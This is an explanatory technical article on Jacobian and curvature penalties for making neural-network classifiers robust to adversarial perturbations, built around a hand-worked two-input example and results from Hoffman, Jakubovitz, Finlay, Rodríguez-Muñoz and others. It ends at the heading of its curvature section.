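# Jacobian and curvature regularisation for robust neural networks, and whether matching sensitivity means matching behaviour

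## How a network's sensitivity to its input is measured

A neural network classifier is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into one score for each class. Its sensitivity is how much those scores change when the input changes slightly. First derivatives give the rate at which the scores change, and second derivatives give how quickly that rate itself changes as the input changes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have trained networks with penalties on these derivatives. Penalising first derivatives is usually called Jacobian regularisation, and penalising second derivatives is usually called curvature regularisation. The original aim was better accuracy on new data. After 2013 it became mostly robustness, meaning that the network keeps its correct answer even when an adversary chooses the small change to the input. In separate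 work, researchers train one network to reproduce another's derivatives, hoping that the copy will then behave like the original.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Take a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes. Its output scores, known as logits, are

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = −x₁ − 3x₂ + 29·max(0, x₁ − 1.1)

The max(0, ·) term is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard nonlinear part of modern networks. It is zero unless x₁ exceeds 1.1. At the input x = (1, −0.5), this term is zero, so z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, and the model correctly picks class 1. The margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, is 1.

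Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, which here gives 0.73 for class 1 and 0.27 for class 2. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class. If the true class is class 1, the loss here is 0.31.

The input-output Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each input coordinate. For example, if its rows at x are (2, 1) and (−1, −3), raising x₂ by 0.01 raises the first logit, z₁, by about 0.01 and lowers the second, z₂, by about 0.03. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) and *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) both differentiate the logits rather than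 the softmax probabilities.

The loss gradient is the derivative of the loss, for the true label, with respect to the input. By the chain rule it is each row of the Jacobian times the error in that class's probability, added up:

(0.73 − 1)·(2, 1) + 0.27·(−1, −3) = (−0.81, −1.08)

This is −0.27 times (3, 4), and (3, 4) is the gradient of the margin. At an input where the same model gives class 1 a probability of 0.999 and the ReLU is still off, the loss gradient shrinks to (−0.003, −0.004), but the Jacobian is unchanged. A small loss gradient can therefore mean that the scores barely respond to the input, or only that the model is confident.

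The input Hessian holds the second derivatives. For the loss at x, its rows are (1.77, 2.36) and (2.36, 3.15), which are the products of the entries of (3, 4) multiplied by 0.73 × 0.27. Its eigenvalues give the curvature, which is 4.9 along the direction (3, 4) and zero at right angles to it. All of this curvature comes from the softmax and the loss, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and each logit taken alone has a Hessian of zero at x. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that the first-order approximation is exact for such a network in a small enough neighbourhood.

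The input Hessian for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would have more than 22 billion entries, so practitioners compute Hessian-vector products instead, which multiply the matrix by one direction without forming it. In the small model, the product for the direction (1, 0) is (1.77, 2.36), the rate at which the loss gradient changes as x₁ increases.

### Sizes of perturbations and of Jacobians

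A perturbation δ is a change added to the input, either by an adversary or by chance. Its L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, its L2 size is the straight-line length, and its L-infinity size is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.03, −0.04), these are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. An L-infinity limit of ε allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once.

Two norms summarise the Jacobian. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √15 or 3.87. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's L2 length, here 3.62. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm and is easier to penalise, but it doesn't show how the stretching varies by direction. A two-by-two Jacobian with the same Frobenius norm that stretched all directions equally would have a spectral norm of only 2.74.

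The right measure of the gradient's size depends on which perturbations the adversary may make. In the linear region around x, where the margin's gradient is (3, 4), an L2 limit of ε lets the margin fall by at most 5ε, because the gradient's L2 length is 5. An L-infinity limit of ε lets it fall by up to 7ε, because the adversary can shift both coordinates by ε, each against the sign of its derivative, and the effects add. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this sum to explain why networks are fragile. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, an L-infinity perturbation of size ε can change the score by εmn. This change grows with n even when ε is fixed, so thousands of invisible pixel changes can together change the score a lot. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly states that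 a linear classifier with weights w is vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations when |w·x| is much smaller than the length of w.

Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the nearest change of label. Jakubovitz and Giryes use this ratio to justify their penalty, and in the small model it is 0.2. A Jacobian norm means little on its own, because doubling both logits doubles the Jacobian and the margin but changes no decisions. For classifiers trained without regularisation or defence on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hoffman and colleagues report an average Frobenius norm of 32.9 and Jakubovitz and Giryes report 0.14. The two groups used different networks, and rescaling the pixels or the scores is enough to change the norm, so these figures do not show that the second network is two hundred times more robust.

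### A point, a neighbourhood, the whole input space

The measures so far describe the network only at the point x. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated region, so it can depend on the region chosen. In the small model, the ReLU stays off within an L2 distance of 0.1 from x, and the constant is 3.62, the spectral norm at x. At a radius of 0.2, the region also includes points with x₁ above 1.1, where the second row of the Jacobian is (28, −3), and the constant rises to 28.2. It is also 28.2 over the whole plane.

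A Lipschitz constant L and a margin together give a safe radius. An L2 perturbation of size ε changes the gap between two scores by at most √2·L·ε, so the label stays the same while that product is below the margin. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives this condition for a constant that is valid everywhere, along with an L-infinity version in which 2 replaces √2. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives it for a constant that is valid only on a stated set around the input. In the small model, the global constant guarantees a radius of 0.025. The local constant would guarantee 0.195 if it were valid that far from the input, but it is valid only out to 0.1, so the guaranteed radius is 0.1.

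The true distance to the nearest change of label is about 0.148. Both guarantees are smaller than this, so they are valid but less useful than tighter ones would be. The gradient estimate of 0.2 is too large, and it also gets the direction wrong. The nearest boundary lies towards larger x₁, but the derivative at x indicates that the margin increases in that direction.

Trained networks can also be more sensitive at the data points than further away. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), local Lipschitz constants were large only in a small neighbourhood of each sample, and the largest was about a thousand times the empirically measured constant. A derivative at a data point can therefore understate or overstate the network's sensitivity nearby.

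### From better generalisation to adversarial attack

Researchers penalised these derivatives before they worried about attackers. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term to the training objective that discourages the output from changing when the input changes slightly. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) give a fuller account in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* and report better test results across several architectures. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, write the penalised quantity as the squared length of the loss gradient. Training has to differentiate that gradient again with respect to the weights, which takes a second backward pass and gives double backpropagation its name. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent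 to Tikhonov Regularization*, connected such penalties to the older practice of adding a little random noise to the training inputs.

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) revived the idea in *Contractive Auto-Encoders* for autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and rebuild the input from it. They penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian. To check the penalty's effect away from the training points, they drew random points on spheres of increasing radius around an input and compared distances before and after encoding. A follow-up, *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, added a penalty on the Hessian to extend the effect further from each sample.

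In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change the answer of every network they studied with perturbations too small for a person to notice. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A trained network's worst-case sensitivity evidently differs greatly from its average sensitivity.

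Szegedy and colleagues looked for the cause of adversarial examples in Lipschitz constants, bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. For the image classifier AlexNet, their bounds for the eight convolutional and fully connected layers multiply to roughly 790,000. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that any exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training.

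Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the contractive penalty to the new problem of adversarial examples, using it layer by layer to reduce computation. On one small MNIST network, the average distortion needed for an attack rose from 0.084 to 0.107, but the attack still succeeded on every example. The error on unaltered digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3%.

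The main alternative to derivative penalties is adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss as much as possible within a set limit on the perturbation's size. Goodfellow and colleagues built these inputs in a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its loss gradient. On MNIST, this training cut a network's error under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%.

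In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the goal of robust training as a nested problem: choose the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the highest loss that any perturbation within a fixed limit can produce. To search for that perturbation, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step on the input and pulls the result back inside the limit. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy on inputs that an attacker may alter within the limit. Their best network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 46% robust accuracy against their strongest attacks.

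Measured robust accuracy can be too high if the attack misses errors, as the small model shows. With an L-infinity limit of 0.14, PGD started at x moves to (0.86, −0.64), where the margin is 0.02 and the label is still right. But the model picks class 2 at (1.14, −0.64), which is also within the limit. PGD finds that input only when it starts with x₁ above 1.1, which happens in one random start in seven. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual examples and found that the final losses were very similar. This is good evidence that their attack missed little, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. The general problem, in which misclassified inputs lie nearby but the gradients are useless to an attacker, is called gradient masking. Later evaluations often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't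 use gradients.

### Two practical questions

The small model gives a reason to doubt that lowering a network's sensitivity makes it robust. The coefficient 29 puts the nearest error at 0.148, but a penalty on the Jacobian at x has no effect on that coefficient because the ReLU is off at x. A penalty at many training points may or may not affect it. Gu and Rigazio had already reported a measurable gain for a network that still failed on every attacked input, so a claim of robustness has to state a limit on the perturbation and be tested with a strong enough attack within that limit.

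Copying a model's sensitivity does not necessarily copy its behaviour. A Jacobian has one row per class and one column per input coordinate regardless of the network's architecture, so one can compare the Jacobians of two different architectures, as Srinivas and Fleuret observe. Jacobian matching uses this to train a student network whose Jacobian agrees with a teacher's at chosen inputs. Deleting the ReLU term from the small model gives a student that has the same logits and Jacobian as the original at x, but picks class 1 at (1.2, −0.5), where the original picks class 2. Matching derivatives alone guarantees even less. Flake and Pearlmutter trained a small network on 100 values of a function's derivative and none of the function itself, and it learned the derivative almost perfectly but got the function wrong.

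## Penalising the first derivative

With a derivative penalty, training minimises the average loss plus a weight λ times a measure of the size of the derivatives at the training inputs. A larger λ gives smaller derivatives and a worse fit to the labels. Using such a penalty requires choosing a derivative and a norm to measure it with, then computing the penalty fast enough to repeat at every training step.

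### Loss gradient, logit Jacobian or class differences

The loss gradient, which Drucker and Le Cun penalised in 1991, takes the least computation because it is a single vector that can be computed in one backward pass. The logit Jacobian contains one gradient vector for every class. A third option, the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), takes the difference between the gradients of each pair of class scores and sums the squared lengths of these differences.

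In the two-class model from the previous section, the Jacobian's rows at x are (2, 1) and (−1, −3). The squared length of the loss gradient is 1.81, the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is 15, and the squared length of the difference between the rows, (3, 4), is 25.

The differences between rows are most directly related to the label, since a perturbation that raises every logit equally doesn't change it. Adding 10x₁ to both logits of the small model leaves its probabilities, labels, loss gradients and the difference between the rows unchanged at every input, but raises the squared Frobenius norm at x from 15 to 235. A penalty on the logit Jacobian therefore suppresses some harmless sensitivity along with the harmful kind. It does limit the harmful kind, because the squared length of the difference between two rows is never more than twice the squared Frobenius norm. Jakubovitz and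 Giryes use this inequality to show that the first-order distance to the nearest change of label is at least the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Frobenius norm. In the small model this bound is 0.183, slightly below the first-order estimate of 0.2.

They also object to the amount of computation the pairwise penalty needs, since K classes make K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand classes. But the pairs don't need to be computed separately. Multiplying out the squares shows that the sum over all ordered pairs equals 2K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, minus twice the squared length of the sum of its rows, so the K class gradients are enough to compute it.

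Jakubovitz and Giryes compared the three penalties using DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, which it estimates with a linear approximation. Their score is the average size of the perturbation DeepFool needs to change the network's prediction, as a fraction of the input's norm. On MNIST, an undefended network scored 0.207. Continuing its training with a penalty raised the score to 0.240 for the loss gradient, 0.300 for the class differences and 0.342 for the logit Jacobian. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network scored 0.012, and the same penalties raised this to 0.014, 0.021 and 0.034 respectively.

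This is limited evidence for penalising the logit Jacobian. The penalties were not equally strong on MNIST, where the network with the Jacobian penalty had 98.4% clean accuracy and the one with the loss-gradient penalty had 99.4%, so part of the gain may reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and robustness. That explanation fails on CIFAR-10, where the Jacobian penalty had the best clean accuracy of the three. DeepFool also relies on gradients, and the experiments predate AutoAttack. On MNIST, the loss-gradient penalty did better against an attack that changes one pixel at a time. Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer's output instead of the logits generally gave less robust networks.

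### The norm of the attack determines the norm of the penalty

Let g be the loss gradient at an input x with n coordinates. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the adversary may choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. Each product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. The worst first-order rise in the loss is therefore

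ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

which is ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient. Under an L2 limit, the worst perturbation points along g itself and the rise is ε times the L2 norm. In the small model with ε = 0.01, the two rises are 0.019 and 0.013. So someone who expects L-infinity attacks should penalise the L1 norm, and someone who expects L2 attacks should penalise the L2 norm.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, state that whichever norm is used to measure the perturbation, the penalty should use its dual norm, which by definition gives the largest first-order rise that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. They add a term for the error of the linear approximation and derive robustness bounds from the result.

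Their argument also explains why some penalties square the gradient norm. A hard limit on the perturbation's size leads to the norm itself. Suppose instead that the adversary may choose any size r but maximises r‖g‖ − r²/(2c), where g is the gradient, c is a constant and the second term discourages large perturbations. The maximum is c‖g‖²/2, at r = c‖g‖, so the corresponding penalty is the squared norm. In training, the squared penalty has the strongest effect on inputs whose gradients are already large and hardly any on those with small gradients.

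The L1 penalty is closely related to the single-step adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues, because their perturbation is the worst first-order one derived above. To first order, the loss at the perturbed input is the original loss plus ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The two methods therefore minimise nearly the same quantity when the loss is close to linear over a distance of ε. When it isn't, they differ, because adversarial training uses the actual loss at the perturbed input, while the penalty uses only the slope at the original input.

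### Penalties and noisy inputs

Training with random noise on the inputs also amounts to a derivative penalty. Let η be noise with mean zero and variance s² in every coordinate, independent across coordinates. To first order, the noise changes the scores by Jη, where J is the Jacobian. When we average the squared length of Jη over the noise, the products of different coordinates cancel and each squared entry of J contributes s² times itself:

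average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² ≈ s²‖J‖²

Penalising the squared change in the scores under small noise is therefore the same as penalising ‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

If the network is instead trained on noisy inputs with the ordinary squared-error loss, the average loss over the noise is the loss on the clean input, plus s²‖J‖², plus a term that multiplies each output's error by that output's curvature. The last term is small when the network fits its targets well, and it is zero for a ReLU network away from the points where a unit switches on or off. This is the setting of Bishop's 1995 result.

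Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, give the expansion for cross-entropy. For noise of equal variance in every coordinate, it becomes

average loss ≈ loss + ½s²·tr(H J Jᵀ) + ½s²·Σ(eₖ · tr Hₖ)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, eₖ is the error in the probability of class k, and Hₖ is the input Hessian of logit k.

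The matrix H makes the penalty depend on confidence. With two classes, the middle term is ½s²p(1−p) times the squared length of the difference between the Jacobian's two rows, where p is the probability of either class. In the small model, p(1−p) is 0.197 at x, so the term is ½s² × 4.92. At an input where the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.999, the Jacobian is the same but the term is about two hundred times smaller. Noise training with cross-entropy therefore penalises the Jacobian mostly at inputs where the network is unsure. Pal and colleagues add a separate term for the squared change in the logits, which contributes s²‖J‖² however confident the network is.

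Finlay and Oberman describe noise training as equivalent to a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient. For cross-entropy, this holds only if we ignore the logits' own curvature and average over labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. The average squared norm is then exactly tr(H J Jᵀ). With the true label, the squared norm can differ a lot from tr(H J Jᵀ).

### A small derivative can mislead

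Consider a classifier with one input x and a score ax, which gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ax)). If the true class is positive, the size of the loss gradient at x = 1 is a/(1 + e^a), and the derivative of the score is a.

Raising a from 1 to 10 makes the classifier almost 600 times less sensitive as measured by its loss gradient, which falls from 0.269 to 0.00045, but ten times more sensitive as measured by the derivative of its logit. The decision boundary stays at x = 0 for every positive a, so an adversary still has to move the input by a distance of 1 to reach it.

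The loss gradient is largest when a is about 1.28. Beyond that value, training can reduce a loss-gradient penalty just by making the scores larger, which also lowers the cross-entropy. If the penalty is on the logit Jacobian instead, training can reduce it by making the scores smaller. The ratio of the score to its derivative is 1 for every value of a, which is the correct distance.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, failed in this way. It trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature, for example 100, and removes the division at test time. The logits entering the softmax are then a hundred times larger than in training, so the loss gradients nearly vanish. Hoffman and colleagues found that the network appeared robust to gradient attacks at a temperature of 1 but was fragile when they ran the attacks at the training temperature of 100.

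The loss on the labels is the main safeguard against shrinking scores, because cross-entropy is low only if the correct score is well above the others. Shrinking all the scores towards zero would therefore raise the loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes rely on this when they argue that the two parts of the objective together increase the ratio of margin to gradient. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of a fall in the Jacobian comes from a better-placed boundary and how much from smaller scores.

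### Computing the penalty

Exact double backpropagation for the loss gradient starts with an ordinary forward pass. A backward pass then computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the software adds the chosen norm of g to the loss. A second backward pass differentiates this total with respect to the weights, including through g.

Computing the exact logit Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which is practical for ten digits but not for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. Hoffman and colleagues instead estimate its squared Frobenius norm from random weighted sums of the class scores. They credit Varga and colleagues (2017) with the same idea and add an analysis of its error. The algorithm works as follows for each training example.

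1. Draw one number per class from a standard normal distribution, and divide the resulting vector by its length to get a random direction v.
2. Multiply each class score by the matching entry of v and add up the results, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input. The result is vᵀJ, a random mixture of the Jacobian's rows.
4. Square the length of vᵀJ and multiply it by C, the number of classes.
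5. Average over the batch, and over further random directions if there are any. Multiply by λ/2, add the result to the loss and differentiate with respect to the weights.

The factor C is there because v has length 1 and no preferred direction. The square of each entry of v averages 1/C, and the product of two different entries averages zero. The squared length of vᵀJ therefore averages ‖J‖²/C.

Take a Jacobian with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the true value is 9 + 16 = 25. A random direction in two dimensions is (cos θ, sin θ), and the estimate is

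2(9cos²θ + 16sin²θ) = 18 + 14sin²θ

A single draw lies between 18 and 32, and its mean is 25 because sin²θ averages one half. The standard deviation is 4.9. Averaging over a batch of 100 inputs with this Jacobian reduces it to 0.49, which is 2% of the true value.

Hoffman and colleagues' formula for the sampled estimate omits the factor C, although the identity just before it and the algorithm both include it. Without C, the estimates in the example would average 12.5, and an estimate for a thousand classes would be a thousand times too small. Anyone who implements the formula as printed will get a much weaker penalty than the paper's λ implies.

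The error stays manageable even with many classes. Hoffman and colleagues show that for C classes, the variance of a single draw, relative to the squared true value, is at most 2(C−1)/(C+2), which is always below 2. A single draw can have a standard deviation of up to about 140% of the true value, but averaging over 100 inputs with similar norms reduces this to about 14%. In their MNIST test with batches of 100, one random direction per example gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and the largest increase they saw was about a factor of 2, for a deeper network on CIFAR-10.

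Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation altogether. They compute the loss gradient, divide it by its L2 length to get a direction d, and from then on treat d as a constant. They then evaluate the loss a short distance h along d and penalise

((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)²

Updating the weights takes only an ordinary backward pass through the two losses. For L-infinity attacks, each entry of d is instead the sign of the corresponding gradient entry divided by the square root of the number of inputs N, and the result estimates the gradient's squared L1 norm divided by N. This method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

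A finite difference also picks up some curvature. In the small model with h = 0.01, it gives 1.88 instead of the exact squared gradient of 1.81 because the loss gets steeper along the step. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage, since a robust network needs both a small slope and a linear approximation that holds nearby.

### How far the Jacobian falls, and how much robustness follows

On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm on test digits from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay alone, the standard penalty on the squared weights, reduced the norm to 4.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced it to 21.5.

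Researchers originally hoped that derivative penalties would improve accuracy on new data, but these experiments give little support for that. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the norm of one network from 115 to 4.0, but accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout raised the norm to 184 and gave the best accuracy, 80.7%. On digits from a different collection, the penalty raised the MNIST networks' accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, which is within the margin of error, while weight decay raised it to 83.3%.

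Robustness improved, but by much less than the norms fell. Hoffman and colleagues write that users can typically double the distance to a successful attack before clean accuracy suffers much. That is useful, but the norm on MNIST fell by a factor of 30. Jakubovitz and Giryes report a similar gap. Their penalty cut the average norm on MNIST from 0.14 to 0.03, a factor of more than four, but DeepFool then needed perturbations only 1.7 times as large. If the margins had stayed the same, the first-order distance would have grown in proportion to the fall in the gradients. Smaller scores probably account for much of the difference, as in the one-input classifier, so the fall in a Jacobian norm is a poor measure of the robustness gained.

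Both groups also reported that their penalty beat single-step adversarial training, but the penalties of this period did worse than the multi-step version. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, Finlay and Oberman's best network made errors on 58.7% of attacked images, compared with 46.0% for a network adversarially trained at that limit. Their network had a lower error on clean images, 9.0% against 16.3%, and took less than half as long to train.

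### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to adversarial training, and on ImageNet. They used a Swin Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture in patches, and started from a network that already had ordinary training. Their objective was

0.8 × loss + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × (L1 norm of the loss gradient)

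with ε = 4/255, the usual L-infinity limit for ImageNet. The network receives pixel values divided by σ = 0.225, so a change of ε in a pixel is a change of ε/σ in the input. Apart from the weights 0.8 and 1.2, this is the clean loss plus the worst first-order rise derived above. They computed the penalty by exact double backpropagation and never trained on perturbed images.

Under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255, the network trained with the penalty kept 51.58% accuracy. Adversarial training with three PGD steps, from the same kind of starting point, kept 56.12%, and ordinary training kept none. Clean accuracy was 77.78% with the penalty and 77.20% with adversarial training. The gap in robust accuracy shrank to 1.18 points at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255, though according to the paper, adversarial training might do better at those limits if it also used them during training. At larger limits the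 gap widened but stayed below ten points under a 100-step PGD attack.

The penalty needs five passes through the network per batch. Three-step adversarial training needs eight, two for each attack step and two for the weight update. The measured times were in about the same ratio, at 1.85 seconds per batch for the penalty and 2.94 for adversarial training. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds, so training with the penalty still took about 2.5 times as long.

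A network can reduce its loss gradient merely by becoming overconfident, as the one-input classifier does when a is large. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the robustness measured with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. Training also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the true class slightly below 1, so ever larger scores no longer keep lowering the loss.

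Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier work mainly to the activation function, the nonlinear part of each unit. Swin Transformers use the GeLU, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. To test this explanation, they made copies of a ResNet-50, an older image classifier that uses ReLUs, with GeLUs and with SiLUs, another smooth function. Swapping the activations reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained all versions briefly and then gave each the same 50 epochs of robust training.

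| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty and only one point with adversarial training.

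A single unit shows why smoothness could matter this much. Let the output be b·φ(wx), where φ is the activation and b and w are weights. Its derivative with respect to the input is bw·φ′(wx). To reduce that derivative, training needs to know how it responds to a change in w, which is

b·φ′(wx) + bwx·φ″(wx)

For a ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. The second term therefore disappears, and the gradient used in training doesn't reflect the jump in the derivative when a change in w switches the unit on or off. The term remains if the activation is smooth.

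Smoothness also helps the penalty affect units that are switched off, such as the ReLU in the small model at x. If a GeLU replaced that ReLU, the same term would add about 12 to one entry of the Jacobian at x, and the penalty would push the coefficient down from 29.

Gradient penalties can still make ReLU networks more robust, despite the result of this experiment. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an exact L1 penalty with the same weight for every activation. At that weight, which was needed to compete with adversarial training, the penalty severely reduced the ReLU network's clean accuracy too. Finlay and Oberman had earlier trained a ReLU version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a squared L2 penalty, computed using finite differences. At an L-infinity limit of 2/255, their penalty reduced the share of attacked images whose true class was missing from the network's top five guesses from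 90% to 53%.

The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that accuracy collapsed even in smooth networks unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. They also had to warm up the learning rate from as low as 10⁻⁵. They suggest that earlier attempts may have failed partly for this reason.

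A heavier penalty gives more robustness and less clean accuracy. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the weight on the loss from 0.8 to 0.6 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 51.58% to 52.48%, but reduced clean accuracy from 77.78% to about 76.2%. This was the most robust setting found, and it was still 3.64 points behind adversarial training. The result came from training the first penalised network for another 30 epochs at the new setting, so training at that setting from the start might give different results.

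### Robot policies, hidden layers and shortcut features

In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a gradient penalty to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. They fine-tuned such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task and the training rewards success. The penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, with respect to the observation. This is a loss-gradient penalty with the action taken in place of the true label. A second penalty limits how much the average action changes between updates, and training includes noise in the observations and actions.

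A theorem supports the Jacobian penalty by bounding the loss of reward. The bound contains the policy's sensitivity multiplied by the size of the observation error, and also a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step can magnify a deviation by 1.1, this factor is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. The theorem is a reason to want a less sensitive policy, but the bound is too loose to predict how much a given reduction in sensitivity will help.

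The measured gains were small. Across five kinds of image disturbance in simulation, the model succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, a similar reinforcement-learning method without the penalties. With rotated images and noisy actions together, the model succeeded in 78.7% of attempts and RIPT-VLA in 78.2%. A version that adjusted the training noise to the model's success rate reached 82.1% in that combined test. Removing either penalty lowered performance in the one group of tasks where Zhang and colleagues tested this, so the Jacobian penalty probably contributes something. However, the success rates above combine its effect with those of the other changes. The disturbances were shifts, rotations, colour changes and blocked or erased regions. None was an adversarial attack, and many were too large for a first-order approximation to describe.

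Zhang and colleagues cap the squared gradient at a fixed maximum to keep the penalty from growing too large, but this cap may weaken the penalty. Above the cap the penalty is constant, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero. The penalty therefore has no effect at the observations where the policy is most sensitive.

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returned to penalising each layer separately, as Gu and Rigazio did in 2014. For each unit, the penalty multiplies the squared derivative of the activation by the squared length of the unit's incoming weight vector. It then sums these products within each layer and averages the sums over the layers. Each layer's sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian, so with a single layer the method reduces to the contractive penalty of Rifai and colleagues. The method needs no double backpropagation, because the forward pass provides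 everything in the formula.

Layer-wise penalties are convenient, but they constrain the network more than the task requires. One layer may amplify a signal that the next layer cancels, so that the whole network barely responds to it, yet a layer-wise penalty still applies to both layers. Hoffman and colleagues object to them for this reason and cite earlier reports that the penalties reduced clean accuracy.

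Martnishn ran 960 experiments on small networks with two or three hidden layers, covering four activations, six regularisation methods, eight datasets and five random seeds. Average accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty and 76.27% with no regularisation. That difference was statistically significant, but the penalty's advantages over dropout (76.55%) and spectral normalisation (76.43%), which limits each layer's spectral norm, were not. Its largest advantage over the average of the other methods was 1.29 points, on a set of 3,500 digits with 40% of the labels wrong. The study included no adversarial attacks, so its results concern accuracy with limited or noisy data and are not evidence of adversarial robustness. Martnishn also suggests the method could suit frontier models because it did well with GeLUs, but networks this small are weak evidence for that.

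All these penalties treat every input direction alike. Pal and colleagues instead reduce sensitivity only to features they suspect are shortcuts, such as a background colour that happens to match the label in the training data. They train the classifier together with an encoder that describes each image with a list of numbers that vary as independently as possible. In every training batch, their method measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds noise to that number in proportion to the correlation. By the noise argument above, this penalises the classifier's squared derivative along each feature with a weight equal to the squared correlation, so a feature with a correlation of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with 0.3.

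The method depends on shortcuts correlating with the label more strongly than genuine features do. That is plausible when the shortcut is simple and nearly perfect in the training data, as when an image's colour predicts the digit. If a genuine feature is the best predictor, the method penalises that feature most. Pal and colleagues reply that the penalty only makes the classifier less sensitive to a feature and doesn't remove it, and they report no loss of performance on data without shortcuts.

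## Penalising curvature

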